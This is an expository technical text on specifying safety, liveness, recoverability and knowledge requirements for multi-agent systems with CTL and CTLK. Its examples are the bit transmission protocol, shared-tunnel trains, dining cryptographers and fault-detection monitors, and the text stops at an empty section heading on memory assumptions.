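# Specifying Safety and Controllability of Multi-Agent Systems with CTL, Knowledge Operators and Fairness Conditions

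## The model of interacting agents and the logic CTL

Computation tree logic (CTL) is a formal language for stating what a system must do, may do or can never do when it has more than one possible future. Engineers use it to verify hardware and software, especially concurrent programs, which run at the same time and affect one another. With some additions, it also works for multi-agent systems, in which several autonomous components act in a shared environment.

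A designer of several interacting programs may want to promise that together they never do harm, always finish their work, and stay under control, but must first say exactly what this promise means. *Model Checking Temporal Epistemic Logic* (Lomuscio and Penczek, 2015) uses a small test case in which trains on separate tracks share a tunnel with room for one, and a controller runs the traffic lights at both ends. The requirement "never two trains in the tunnel" seems clear. "Every waiting train gets through" is less clear, because it could mean on every possible course of events or only on those where the train ahead eventually leaves. Similarly, "the controller can always clear the tunnel" might mean that some course of events leads to an empty tunnel, or that the controller has a way of emptying it whatever the trains do. Distinguishing such readings requires an exact model of how the parts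 interact and an exact language for describing its possible futures.

Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, argued that the prevailing notions of program correctness reduce to two: invariance, where a property holds throughout execution, and eventuality, where one situation always eventually leads to another. He was thinking partly of operating systems, which don't normally halt and so can't be judged by whether they terminate with the right answer. His work led to linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes one execution at a time. Clarke and Emerson (1982), in *Design and synthesis of synchronization skeletons using branching time temporal logic*, a 1981 workshop paper, introduced CTL, which describes all the possible continuations of a state together. The paper also introduced the term "model checking", according to the *In Memoriam* for Emerson from CAV, a conference on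 computer-aided verification. The model of agents came later, from separate research on knowledge in distributed systems. Several groups developed it independently, and *Reasoning About Knowledge*, by Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995), made it standard.

### Interpreted systems

The model is an interpreted system, which consists of several agents and an environment. Anything that can be described by its own states and actions can be an agent, including a train or a traffic light. Jamroga and Penczek, in *Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, find no conclusive definition of the term and treat multi-agent systems mainly as a way of thinking and talking about things. The environment contains everything relevant that belongs to no single agent. Sergot (2008), in *‘Interpreted Systems’ and Epistemic Logic*, gives messages in transit and sensor values as examples. Formally,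 the environment is one more agent, numbered 0.

Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi (2015), in *MCMAS*, a description of the verification tool of that name, define an interpreted system by these components, the first four of them given separately for each agent i:

- L_i, a finite set of local states. A local state is everything agent i has access to at one moment.
- Act_i, a finite set of actions, which may include an action for doing nothing.
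- P_i, the protocol, a function from each local state to the non-empty set of actions that the agent may perform there.
- τ_i, the local transition function. It takes the agent's local state and a joint action (one action from every agent and from the environment) and returns the agent's next local state.
- I, the set of initial global states. A global state is a tuple (l_0, l_1, …, l_n) with one local state for the environment and one for each agent, a snapshot of the whole.
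- h, the labelling, which fixes the atomic propositions true in each global state. These are plain facts such as "train 1 is in the tunnel".

An agent's protocol takes only its local state as input, so the agent cannot respond to a difference that its local state does not reflect, even if that difference matters to the designer, who sees the whole tuple. The transition functions are deterministic, so the current global state and the actions of the agents and the environment determine the next global state. Uncertainty about the future therefore comes only from the initial state and from protocols that permit more than one action. For example, the modeller represents possible message loss as an action available to the environment.

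These rules mechanically determine a graph whose nodes are the reachable global states. The construction starts from the initial global states. In each state, it considers every joint action, made up of one action for each agent and one for the environment, that the protocols permit. The transition functions give the next global state for each joint action, and an arrow connects the two states. The same step is repeated for every new global state until no more appear. The procedure ends because the sets of local states are finite. There are often far fewer reachable global states than possible tuples of local states.

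In this graph all agents move at the same time, but an agent can wait if its protocol includes an action for doing nothing. Lomuscio and Penczek also describe an interleaved variant, in which a single action occurs at each step. All agents with that action in their repertoire perform it together, and the others stay idle.

A path is an infinite sequence of global states, each reached from the previous one by a possible joint action. Because no protocol returns an empty set of actions, every reachable state has at least one successor, so every finite stretch of behaviour can be extended to a path. The literature on knowledge in distributed systems uses runs instead. Following the 1995 book, *Using Counterfactuals in Knowledge-Based Programming* (Halpern and Moses, 2018) defines a run as a function from points in time to global states. It also lets the modeller restrict attention to a set of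 admissible runs, which is how fairness conditions are imposed.

### The formulas of CTL and their meaning

Writing the successors of a state beneath it, then their successors beneath them, and so on without end, produces an infinite tree in which every branch is a path through the graph. Computation tree logic (CTL) is named after this tree. Whether a CTL formula is true at a state depends on the tree rooted at that state.

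Clarke, Emerson and Sistla, in *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications*, build the language from atomic propositions, negation (¬), conjunction (∧) and four temporal forms:

- AX φ holds at a state if φ holds at every immediate successor, and EX φ if φ holds at some immediate successor.
- A[φ U ψ], with U for "until", holds at s_0 if every path s_0, s_1, s_2, … has a position i ≥ 0 such that ψ holds at s_i and φ holds at every earlier position. E[φ U ψ] holds if at least one path has such a position.

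The most commonly used operators are abbreviations. AF φ stands for A[true U φ] and EF φ for E[true U φ]. EG φ is ¬AF ¬φ, and AG φ is ¬EF ¬φ. The first letter quantifies over paths (A for all, E for some) and the second over positions on a path (F for some position, G for every position).

A scenario of Jamroga and Penczek gives a tree small enough to read these on. Two robots push a carriage from opposite sides around a circular track with positions 0, 1 and 2. Depending on who pushes harder, the carriage moves one place clockwise, moves one place anticlockwise or stays put. From position 0 the tree begins like this:

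```
              0
     ┌────────┼────────┐
     0        1        2
   ┌─┼─┐    ┌─┼─┐    ┌─┼─┐
   0 1 2    0 1 2    0 1 2
```

Write pos1 for "the carriage is at position 1", and likewise for the others. At the root:

- EF pos1, "on some path, eventually position 1", is true. The middle branch gets there in one step.
- AF pos1, "on all paths, eventually position 1", is false. On the leftmost branch the robots balance each other forever and the carriage never moves.
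- EG pos0, "on some path, always position 0", is true, and the leftmost branch is again the witness.
- AG pos0, "on all paths, always position 0", is false, since one push refutes it. AG (pos0 ∨ pos1 ∨ pos2) is true: the carriage never leaves the track.

If the carriage moved forward exactly one place at every step, the tree would have only one branch, 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, …, and AF pos1 and EF pos1 would both be true. A and E can give different results only when some state in the tree has more than one possible next state.

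"Eventually" includes the present because the position i may be 0, so AF pos0 is true at the root before anything has happened. It also sets no deadline. Pnueli had already set aside the question of whether a system responds within ten milliseconds or ten seconds, and plain CTL has no operator for measuring such a delay. Nested X operators can count steps, but a step need not have a fixed length. CTL also requires each temporal operator to have its own path quantifier directly in front of it. A richer logic, CTL*, lifts this restriction and can express properties that no CTL formula can, for instance that every path reaches a moment after which φ always holds.

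CTL formulas can be nested, and most useful requirements depend on nesting. Clarke and colleagues take two processes that must not use a critical region of their code at the same time. Each process i is either in its noncritical region (N_i), trying to enter the critical one (T_i) or inside it (C_i), and the model records only moves between these regions. In their solution, EF (C_1 ∧ C_2) is false at the start because no path leads to a state with both processes inside. The formula AG (T_1 → AF C_1) is true. To evaluate it, one visits every reachable state in which process 1 is trying to enter and checks whether every branch of the tree below that state reaches C_1. This is the branching form of Pnueli's eventuality, with a request on the left of the arrow and its fulfilment on the right.

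Model checking uses an algorithm to decide whether a formula holds in a finite model. The algorithm takes a description of the system and a formula, and the system satisfies the formula if it holds at every initial state. Before model checking, people verified concurrent programs by constructing proofs by hand from axioms and inference rules, which Clarke and colleagues describe as tedious and requiring a good deal of ingenuity. They argued that finite-state systems do not need such proofs, because a program can work through the graph of global states and determine where each part of the formula is true. If AG φ fails, the tool can often also return a path to a state where φ is false, which shows the designer how the failure occurs. The obstacle is that the number of global states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe them.

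### The bit transmission protocol

One small protocol can illustrate nearly everything that CTL and its extensions can express about agents. A Sender has one bit, 0 or 1, to communicate to a Receiver over a line that may lose messages in either direction but never alters them. The problem, which Halpern and Moses credit to the 1995 book, is how the Sender can be sure that the bit has arrived. In the usual solution, the Sender sends the bit in every round until it receives an acknowledgement, and then stops. The Receiver stays silent until the bit arrives, and from the next round on it sends acknowledgements forever.

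Lomuscio and colleagues write this down as an interpreted system with two agents and an environment. The Sender's local state consists of its bit and a note of whether an acknowledgement has come in, which makes four local states. The Receiver has three: empty, r0 (it has received a 0) and r1 (it has received a 1). The unreliable line is the environment, and in every round it may perform any one of four actions:

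- sendSR delivers messages both ways.
- sendS delivers only what the Sender sends.
- sendR delivers only what the Receiver sends.
- sendNone delivers nothing.

The environment's own local state merely records which of the four it performed last. At the start the bit is 0 or 1, the Receiver is empty and no acknowledgement has arrived, which gives two initial states. The Sender's four local states and the Receiver's three would allow twelve combinations. Six are reachable:

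| Sender | Receiver | Situation | Environment actions that change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| bit 0, no acknowledgement | empty | nothing has arrived | sendS, sendSR |
| bit 0, no acknowledgement | r0 | the bit has arrived | sendR, sendSR |
| bit 0, acknowledgement | r0 | the acknowledgement has arrived | none |
| bit 1, no acknowledgement | empty | nothing has arrived | sendS, sendSR |
| bit 1, no acknowledgement | r1 | the bit has arrived | sendR, sendSR |
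| bit 1, acknowledgement | r1 | the acknowledgement has arrived | none |

The rules exclude the missing combinations, such as a Receiver that holds a 1 when the Sender's bit is 0, or a Sender that has an acknowledgement from a Receiver that is still empty. Strictly speaking, a global state also contains the environment's record of its last action, which makes 48 conceivable global states, of which 18 are reachable. The record does not affect what can happen next, so the six combinations are usually enough to reason with. Sergot gives the environment only one local state and arrives at the same six.

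Lomuscio and Sergot (2002), in *The bit transmission problem revisited*, study versions of the example in which an agent fails to do what the protocol requires or does something it forbids, and they add a controller to enforce compliance.

In the basic version, let recbit be true when the Receiver has the bit and recack when the Sender has an acknowledgement. AG (recack → recbit) holds because the Receiver has the bit in both situations in the table where the Sender has an acknowledgement. This means that the Sender never stops too early. EF recack also holds at the start, since two rounds are enough, for example sendS followed by sendR. But AF recbit is false. The environment's protocol permits sendNone in every round, so the Sender may repeat its bit forever while the Receiver stays empty. A line that drops messages at random is unlikely to behave this way, so Lomuscio and colleagues add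 the fairness condition that the line must work in both directions infinitely often.

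## Writing safety, liveness and recoverability requirements in CTL

In the bit transmission protocol, AG (recack → recbit) is true and AF recbit is false. The first formula is a safety requirement, which rules out something bad, here an acknowledgement for a bit that has not arrived. The second is a liveness requirement, which requires something good, here the arrival of the bit. Leslie Lamport drew this distinction in a 1977 paper on proving multiprocess programs correct. Proving safety means showing that some condition holds at the start and that no step breaks it. Proving liveness usually means finding a quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall forever.

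### Safety and liveness defined

In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) made the distinction between safety and liveness exact. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states (if a program terminates, its last state repeats forever) and a property as a set of such sequences. A system has the property if all its executions belong to the set.

- P is a safety property if every sequence outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P. In symbols, if σ ∉ P, there is an i such that σ_i β ∉ P for every infinite β, where σ_i is the first i states of σ. The usual name for such a beginning is a bad prefix.
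- P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states α has some infinite continuation β with αβ ∈ P.

Mutual exclusion is a safety property whose bad prefixes end when two processes are in their critical regions at the same time. First-come-first-served is also a safety property, and the bad thing is serving a request while an earlier one still waits. Termination, guaranteed service and starvation freedom are liveness properties. Starvation freedom requires a process to make progress infinitely often, so the good thing is an endless series of events and doesn't happen at a single moment, whereas a safety violation always does.

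Whether a requirement is a safety or a liveness property does not depend on the system it applies to, because both definitions range over all sequences of states, including those the system cannot produce. For example, if the line in the bit transmission protocol is dead and the environment can only perform sendNone, "the bit eventually arrives" is still a liveness property. After any number of failures, there is a possible continuation in which the bit arrives, even though this system has no such path.

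Alpern and Schneider argued against any looser definition of liveness because it would admit some property that a finite sequence can irreparably violate, and that sequence would then be a bad thing that the property forbids. They also considered stricter definitions, including absolute liveness, which requires that a sequence with the property still have it after any finite sequence is added in front. This excludes guaranteed service, because a sequence with no requests and no services has that property but loses it when a single request is added in front. They conceded that nobody can prove a definition of liveness correct, since "good thing" and "bad thing" are not well-defined concepts.

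Many requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties. For example, "a until b" combines the safety property that nothing other than a comes before b with the liveness property that b eventually comes. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given a property P, let P̄ be the set of sequences whose finite beginnings all have some continuation in P. P̄ is a safety property that contains P. Let L consist of P together with everything outside P̄. The sequences in both P̄ and L are exactly those in P. L is a liveness property because every finite sequence α has a continuation in L. If α has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in L. If it has none, all its continuations lie outside P̄ and are therefore in L.

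The theorem concerns single sequences, but a CTL formula is true or false of a whole tree. *Safety and Liveness in Branching Time* (Manolios and Trefler, 2001) therefore replaces finite beginnings of sequences with incomplete trees, and *A Lattice-Theoretic Characterization of Safety and Liveness* (Manolios and Trefler, 2003) gives a simpler general account. In an incomplete tree, either all branches stop by some finite depth, or at least one branch stops while others may run on forever. These two cases give universal and existential versions of both safety and liveness, which match the quantifiers A and E. AF p is universally live, because any tree of finite depth can be completed by adding p at the end of every branch. It is not existentially live, because an incomplete tree may already contain an infinite branch without p, which no extension can remove. EF p is live in both senses, because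 adding p to one unfinished branch is enough. Every property of trees is still the intersection of a safety and a liveness property in three of the four possible pairings. The exception is universal safety with existential liveness, for which AF p is a counterexample.

### Patterns for safety and response

In practice, most requirements follow a few patterns. Raimondi's *Using multi-agent systems to go beyond temporal patterns verification* describes writing them as a standard skill for software engineers and cites a repository of such patterns that Dwyer and colleagues published in 1999.

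The simplest safety requirements have the form AG ¬bad. For example, AG ¬(tunnel_1 ∧ tunnel_2) means that trains 1 and 2 are never in their shared tunnel at the same time. One finite path to a state with both trains inside refutes the formula. AG (recack → recbit) has the same form, with recack ∧ ¬recbit as the bad state.

The pattern for response is AG (request → AF response). "Every waiting train gets through" becomes AG (wait_1 → AF tunnel_1) for train 1, and similarly for the others. Without AG, the formula covers only trains that are waiting at the start. With EF instead of AF, it requires only that a waiting train always has a possible way through, so a train could still wait forever. Even the correct formula allows behaviour a designer may not want: a response that nobody requested, one response to several requests, or a response that is already present when the request comes.

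As Kfoury (2018), in *Model-Checking*, points out, the linear-time logic LTL can express both patterns, as G ¬bad and G (request → F response). This may suggest that one can always translate an LTL formula by putting an A before each temporal operator, but the method fails for a common requirement, "the system eventually settles down for good". In LTL this is FG stable. Katoen (2007), in *CTL, LTL and CTL∗*, gives a model with three states that separates it from AF AG stable:

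```
  s0 (stable) ───→ s1 (not stable) ───→ s2 (stable)
  may stay here                         stays here forever
```

Every path eventually stays stable, either by remaining in s0 or by reaching s2, so FG stable holds. But AG stable is false at s0, because the system can move from there to s1, which is not stable. The path that remains in s0 therefore never reaches a state where AG stable is true, so AF AG stable fails. No CTL formula is equivalent to FG stable.

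Some safety requirements concern the order of events, such as "no b before a". A first attempt is A[¬b U a], but U also requires a to happen eventually. In the bit transmission protocol, A[¬recack U recbit] is false even though no acknowledgement ever precedes the bit, because on some path the bit never arrives. The version without this extra requirement is called weak until, written W, and Katoen defines it through a negated E[… U …]. For this case it simplifies to:

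¬E[¬a U (b ∧ ¬a)]

The formula requires that b never occur unless a has occurred in the same state or an earlier one. It is true in the protocol with recbit for a and recack for b. The stricter formula ¬E[¬a U b] requires a to occur in an earlier state than b. It is also true in the protocol, because the Receiver starts acknowledging only in the round after the bit arrives. Neither formula restricts what happens after the first a. If every b needs a new a, the model must record whether an earlier b has already used the last a.

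### Recoverability

Designers often want a system to be recoverable. Tripakis (2019), in *Formal Specification*, gives the example "it is possible to recover from any fault", and an exercise in Masaryk University's *IA169 System Verification and Assurance* requires that there always be an option to reset the system. In CTL, the reset requirement is AG EF reset, which means that from every reachable state, some path leads to a reset.

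This is a third kind of requirement because it is not a property of single executions. An execution that never resets may be acceptable, provided that a reset was available at every point along it, but the execution alone does not show whether it was. Katoen proves that no LTL formula is equivalent to AG EF reset. AG EF reset holds in a system with a state "work" that can repeat itself or move to a state "reset". If "reset" is deleted, "work" can only repeat itself, and AG EF reset no longer holds. Every path of the smaller system is also a path of the larger one. An LTL formula holds in a system when it holds on all its paths, so any LTL formula true of the larger system is also true of the smaller one. Since AG EF reset is true only of the larger system, no LTL formula is equivalent to it.

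Designers often start from a permissive model and then restrict it, for instance by removing actions from a protocol. After doing so, they have to check the model's recoverability requirements again. Kfoury notes that removing paths never makes a true LTL formula false, but it can make a true CTL formula false. For example, removing sendR and sendSR from the environment in the bit transmission protocol leaves AG (recack → recbit) true but makes AG EF recack false.

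The nearest linear requirement is that resets happen infinitely often, which is AG AF reset in CTL. Drawn as a tree, the system with "work" and "reset" separates the two formulas. Let the system return to work after each reset:

```
              work
        ┌──────┴──────┐
      work          reset
    ┌───┴───┐         │
  work    reset     work
```

At every "work" the right-hand branch offers a reset, so AG EF reset is true. The path that always takes the left-hand branch never resets, so AG AF reset is false. Two changes to the model complete the comparison:

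| Model | EF reset | AG EF reset | AG AF reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| work can repeat or lead to reset | true | true | false |
| work always leads to reset | true | true | true |
| as in the first row, but work can also lead to a state that only repeats itself | true | false | false |

AG AF reset always implies AG EF reset, because every state has at least one path. An emergency stop should always be available without having to be used repeatedly, so AG EF fits. A periodic self-test must actually take place, so it needs AG AF. Plain EF reset is too weak for either; in the last row, it is true at the start although the system can later get stuck. AG EF reset also allows the path to the reset to pass through states that cause damage. If this matters, AG E[¬damage U reset] requires a path on which no damage occurs before the reset.

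Researchers once disputed the need for such formulas. Lamport concluded that linear time suited concurrent programs better than branching time. Replying in *“Sometimes” and “Not Never” Revisited*, Emerson and Halpern agreed that linear time is generally adequate for verifying an existing program, where one mostly cares about what holds on all paths. But they pointed out that when a program is meant to have several choices open, a complete specification must state that these alternatives exist.

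*Computational Tree Logic (CTL)* (Farzan, 2020) compares two vending machines. After payment, the first enters a state from which it may deliver either soda or beer. The second randomly blocks one of its two selection buttons, so only one drink remains possible. Both machines produce the same sequences of payments and drinks, so no linear-time property can distinguish them. The CTL formula AG (pay → AX (EX soda ∧ EX beer)) is true only of the first. But the customer has no more control over the drink at the first machine than at the second, because the machine makes the choice. E means only that a suitable path exists, which is weaker than an agent having a strategy to bring it about.

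### Requirements that hold for the wrong reason

An implication is true whenever its left-hand side is false, so AG (request → AF response) holds vacuously if no request ever occurs, whatever the system does about responses. The sequence without requests that Alpern and Schneider used against absolute liveness is an example, since it satisfies guaranteed service although nobody is served. Safety formulas have a similar weakness. Two processes that never leave their noncritical regions satisfy the safety formula AG ¬(C_1 ∧ C_2) as well as AG (T_1 → AF C_1).

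In a model of several agents, a small mistake can make a request-response requirement hold only because no request ever occurs. A protocol may omit the action that makes a request, or the labelling may attach "request" to a state that the system never reaches. The model checker then reports that the requirement holds, and the designer sees nothing unusual. Checking EF request as well reveals the problem. If the response might be present all the time, EF (request ∧ ¬response) is the better check, since it confirms that some request has to wait for its response.

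When a model has several initial states, EF request can fail even though requests are possible from some of them. A system satisfies a formula only if the formula is true at every initial state, so, as Katoen warns, a system can fail both a formula and its negation. In the bit transmission protocol, "the Receiver can come to hold a 1" fails because it is false when the initial bit is 0, and "the Receiver never holds a 1" fails because it is false when the initial bit is 1. If EF request fails, the designer should therefore also check AG ¬request. If that formula holds, requests are impossible and the response formula is vacuous. Otherwise, requests are possible from only some of the initial states.

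These checks detect an antecedent that never holds, but not vacuity caused by fairness conditions that leave no paths to check.

### A liveness requirement that one path refutes

Conversely, a sensible requirement can fail because of a path that nobody expects to see in practice. The bit transmission protocol is meant to ensure that the Sender eventually receives an acknowledgement, AF recack. This formula is false for the same reason as AF recbit, namely that the environment may perform sendNone in every round. After the first round the global state no longer changes, so a model checker can present this infinite path as a loop. Only the whole path violates the requirement, because after any finite number of lost messages the next one might still get through.

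Even without sendNone in the environment's protocol, the bit may never arrive. The environment can still perform sendR in every round, which delivers only what the Receiver sends, and the Receiver has nothing to send yet. AG (recbit → AF recack) is also false, because the environment can perform sendS forever, so that the bit arrives but every acknowledgement is lost. Removing every action that can lose a message would make AF recack true, but it would also assume a reliable line, which the protocol is meant to work without.

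Weakening the formula to AG EF recack does not help. The weaker formula is true, because from each of the six situations some sequence of deliveries leads to an acknowledgement, but this means only that the line could work. It does not guarantee that the Sender's message will get through. Katoen (2019) describes the general problem in *Model Checking Lecture #14*: liveness properties constrain infinite behaviour, and unrealistic executions can refute them even when nothing is wrong with the model. The usual repair is to add fairness conditions, which exclude these executions from the check without changing the formula or the protocol.

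## Adding knowledge to the requirements

In the bit transmission protocol, AG (recack → recbit) guarantees that the Sender never stops too early. Most designers would say instead that the Sender stops only when it knows that the bit has arrived. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) calls it ironic that designers reason this way all the time, while formal descriptions and proofs of protocols traditionally avoided mentioning knowledge. CTL has no operator for knowledge either. Its formulas are about global states, which the designer sees but the agents usually don't. CTLK adds operators for what an agent can tell from its own local state.

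### Knowledge as indistinguishability

Agent i cannot distinguish two global states s and s′ if it has the same local state in both, written s ∼_i s′. The operator K_i, "agent i knows that", is defined by this relation:

K_i φ holds at s if φ holds at every reachable global state s′ with s ∼_i s′.

The formula ¬K_i ¬φ means that i considers φ possible, and K_i φ ∨ K_i ¬φ means that i knows whether φ is true.

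If the Sender has bit 0 and an acknowledgement, only one of the six reachable situations matches its local state. The Receiver holds the bit in that situation, so K_Sender recbit is true. If the Sender has bit 0 but no acknowledgement, two situations match, one in which the Receiver is empty and one in which it holds a 0, so the Sender knows neither recbit nor ¬recbit.

What an agent knows depends on every agent's protocol, because the protocols determine which states are reachable. The Sender knows recbit after an acknowledgement only because no reachable state combines an acknowledgement with an empty Receiver. If a faulty Receiver could send acknowledgements before the bit arrived, such a state would become reachable. The Sender would have the same local states as before, but it would no longer know recbit after an acknowledgement, even on runs where the bit had arrived.

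Knowledge and temporal operators can be nested in either order, with different meanings. AF K_i φ means that on every path, agent i will eventually know φ. K_i AF φ means that agent i already knows φ will eventually hold, though it may not know when φ does.

CTL cannot express such requirements, because the truth of a CTL formula at a state depends only on the tree of possible futures from that state. Suppose the Receiver's local state also contained a copy of the Sender's bit, and the Receiver's protocol ignored the copy. The graph of global states would have the same structure and the atomic propositions would have the same truth values, so every CTL formula would also keep its truth value, even though the Receiver would now know the bit from the start.

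For a single fixed model, a designer can express knowledge in plain temporal logic. If the designer introduces an atomic proposition l for a particular local state of agent i, then K_i φ holds in that local state exactly when AG (l → φ) holds from every initial state. Lomuscio and Penczek mention early work that used local propositions in this way. However, the designer has to find the right local states by hand and revise the formulas whenever the model changes.

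### The S5 principles

Because "has the same local state as" is an equivalence relation, K_i obeys a set of principles that logicians call S5:

- Distribution: K_i φ ∧ K_i (φ → ψ) → K_i ψ. An agent knows whatever follows from things it knows.
- Truth: K_i φ → φ. Only true things can be known, which is the usual way to separate knowledge from belief.
- Positive introspection: K_i φ → K_i K_i φ. An agent that knows something knows that it knows it.
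- Negative introspection: ¬K_i φ → K_i ¬K_i φ. An agent that doesn't know something knows that it doesn't.
- Necessitation: if φ holds at every reachable state, so does K_i φ.

The truth principle holds because every state is indistinguishable from itself. The two introspection principles hold because the truth of K_i φ depends only on i's local state, so it is the same in all the states that i cannot tell apart. Necessitation is a strong principle, since it gives every agent knowledge of the whole design, including the other agents' protocols.

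### What groups know

Three more operators describe the knowledge of a group Γ of agents. Lomuscio and colleagues define them by combining the members' relations ∼_i:

- E_Γ φ, "everyone in Γ knows φ", holds at s if φ holds at every reachable state that at least one member cannot distinguish from s. This uses the union of the relations.
- D_Γ φ, "φ is distributed knowledge in Γ", holds at s if φ holds at every reachable state that no member can distinguish from s. This uses their intersection. (The clause printed in Lomuscio and Penczek's chapter goes through the members one at a time, which makes D mean the same as E.)
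- C_Γ φ, "φ is common knowledge in Γ", holds at s if φ holds at every state that a chain of steps can reach from s, where each step joins two reachable states that some member cannot distinguish. This uses the transitive closure of the union.

A group has distributed knowledge of whatever its members would know if they pooled their local states. Suppose the bit has arrived but the acknowledgement has not. The Receiver knows recbit but not whether its acknowledgement arrived, and the Sender knows ¬recack but not whether the bit arrived. Neither knows recbit ∧ ¬recack, but they have distributed knowledge of it. Halpern and Moses describe deadlock detection as a process in which the processors first have distributed knowledge of the deadlock, and the detection algorithm then makes it known to one of them.

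Common knowledge of φ is equivalent to the infinite conjunction E φ ∧ E E φ ∧ E E E φ ∧ …, in which everyone knows φ, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Halpern and Moses use the muddy children puzzle to show that these levels can make a practical difference. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each sees only the other's. Both know that someone is muddy. But Alice thinks she may be clean, in which case Bob would see no mud, so she doesn't know that Bob knows it. Their father then says aloud that at least one of them is muddy, and repeatedly asks each child whether they can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both answer no the first time. Alice concludes from Bob's "no" that he saw mud on her, Bob reasons likewise, and both answer yes the second time. Without the announcement they would always answer no, even though both already knew that someone was muddy.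 Telling each of them privately would not have helped.

### Trains, secrets and anonymous payments

For the trains that share a tunnel, Lomuscio and Penczek give two requirements about knowledge:

- AG (tunnel_1 → K_1 ¬tunnel_2): when train 1 is in the tunnel, it knows that train 2 is not.
- AG (¬tunnel_1 → ¬K_1 tunnel_2 ∧ ¬K_1 ¬tunnel_2): when train 1 is outside, it does not know whether train 2 is in the tunnel.

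Both are true in their model. The first is equivalent to mutual exclusion, AG ¬(tunnel_1 ∧ tunnel_2). Train 1's local state determines whether tunnel_1 is true, so when train 1 is in the tunnel, it is also in the tunnel in every state it cannot distinguish from the present one. If the tunnel never holds both trains, train 2 is outside in all of those states. The same argument shows that, for any proposition p that depends only on agent i's local state, AG (p → φ) is true exactly when AG (p → K_i φ) is. This makes precise the designer's explanation for why the Sender may stop. It also means that the knowledge operator adds little to requirements of this form. It adds more when a requirement says that an agent must not know something, as the second one does, or when one agent has to know about another's knowledge.

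The basic secrecy requirement is AG ¬K_i secret. Koleini, Ritter and Ryan (2013), in *Verification of agent knowledge in dynamic access control policies*, give an example from a system for reviewing conference papers. The author of a paper should never find out who reviews it. If a_1 is the author of paper p_1, the requirement for a possible reviewer a_2 is:

AG (reviewer(p_1, a_2) → ¬K_{a_1} reviewer(p_1, a_2))

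Suppose Alice has submitted a paper and is also on the programme committee. The system shows her how many papers each reviewer has and lists all of them except her own. If it shows a count of five for a colleague but lists only four papers, she knows that the colleague is reviewing hers. Each permission looks harmless, and Alice never reads her reviewer's name. Koleini and colleagues point out that earlier policy checkers could not detect such leaks because they assumed that an agent knows only what it can read.

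The requirement AG ¬K_i secret prevents agent i from ever knowing that the secret proposition is true, but still allows it to learn that the proposition is false. Hiding a bit completely requires AG (¬K_i bit0 ∧ ¬K_i bit1). Restricting a model can also break secrecy, whereas it preserves an ordinary safety requirement of the form AG ¬bad. If the designer removes the initial state in which the Sender's bit is 1, the Receiver knows the bit before any message arrives, because the bit is 0 in every state it still considers possible.

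The dining cryptographers protocol specifies both what its participants must learn and what they must not. David Chaum introduced it with a story about three cryptographers at a restaurant, who learn that someone has arranged to pay the bill anonymously. The payer is either one of them or the US National Security Agency (NSA). They want to find out whether the NSA paid, without revealing which of them paid if it did not. Each flips a coin that only he and the neighbour on his right can see. Each then says aloud whether the two coins he sees, his own and his left-hand neighbour's, show the same side or different sides. A cryptographer who paid says the opposite of what he sees.

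An odd number of "different" answers means that one of them paid, and an even number means that the NSA did. This is because the number of neighbouring pairs that differ in a circle of coins is always even, and a payer's false answer changes the count by one. Suppose coins 1, 2 and 3 show heads, tails and heads, and cryptographer 2 has paid. Cryptographer 1 sees coins 3 and 1 and answers "same". Cryptographer 2 sees coins 1 and 2, which differ, but answers "same" because he paid. Cryptographer 3 sees coins 2 and 3 and answers "different". The count is one, so cryptographer 1 knows that one of the others paid. But he cannot see coin 2. If it showed heads, cryptographer 2's answer would be true and cryptographer 3's would be false, so cryptographer 1 cannot tell which of them paid.

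Lomuscio and Penczek express the purpose of the protocol in two formulas. For cryptographer 1 the first is:

AG ((odd ∧ ¬paid_1) → AX (K_1 (paid_2 ∨ paid_3) ∧ ¬K_1 paid_2 ∧ ¬K_1 paid_3))

If the count is odd and he has not paid, then at the next step he knows that one of the others paid, without knowing which. The second formula covers the even case:

AG (even → AX C_{1,2,3} (¬paid_1 ∧ ¬paid_2 ∧ ¬paid_3))

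If the count is even, it becomes common knowledge that none of them paid. This is possible because everyone hears all the answers, so every local state includes the parity, and no chain of indistinguishable states can lead from an even count to an odd one.

Both formulas hold in the model, but the first is true partly because of how the model represents the agents. A cryptographer's local state records whether his two coins matched, whether he paid, and the parity of the answers, but not who gave which answer. A real diner hears who gave which answer, and the verification alone does not show whether this would reveal the payer. The example with coin 2 shows that it would not. *Optimizing Epistemic Model Checking using Conditional Independence* (2016) also treats a coin flip as a free choice between 0 and 1, without assigning probabilities. A coin that almost always lands heads would therefore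 satisfy the same formulas, though it would let cryptographer 1 guess the payer with near certainty.

### Alarms that mean knowledge

A monitor that watches for faults usually cannot see a fault directly and has to infer it from sensor readings. Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Design of Asynchronous Fault Detection and Identification Components*, specify such monitors, which they call diagnosers, for systems like satellites. They use a linear-time logic with past operators and a knowledge operator. If "fault" means that the fault has occurred at some time up to now, and M is the monitor, their main requirements look like this in CTLK:

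- Correctness, AG (alarm → fault): there are no false alarms.
- Completeness, AG (fault → AF alarm): every fault eventually sets off the alarm.
- Diagnosability, AG (fault → AF K_M fault): the sensors always provide enough information, sooner or later, to establish the fault.
- Maximality, AG (K_M fault → alarm): the alarm is on whenever the monitor knows of the fault.

They prove that whenever a correct alarm goes off, the monitor knows there is a fault, AG (alarm → K_M fault). The reason is the same as for the train in the tunnel. The alarm depends only on what the monitor has observed, so if some fault-free run produced the same observations, the alarm would go off there too, falsely.

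Diagnosability is a property of the plant and its sensors, and no monitor can make up for the lack of it. Bozzano and colleagues note that few real plants are diagnosable on every run. For example, nobody can tell that a light bulb has burnt out until someone tries to switch it on. No monitor can be complete for such a plant, so they offer a weaker requirement, that the alarm must go off on runs where the available observations eventually establish the fault. A maximal monitor meets this requirement automatically.

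The running example has two sensors with a battery each. The monitor can observe whether the two sensor outputs differ, but not the outputs themselves. If the model allows at most one fault, the monitor can never know which sensor is faulty. Some runs do reveal a leak in battery 1. For example, the system may switch both sensors to battery 2 while battery 1 is charged, and the monitor then sees battery 1 discharge. To detect the leak this way, the monitor has to remember that battery 1 was charged before.

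### Three assumptions about memory

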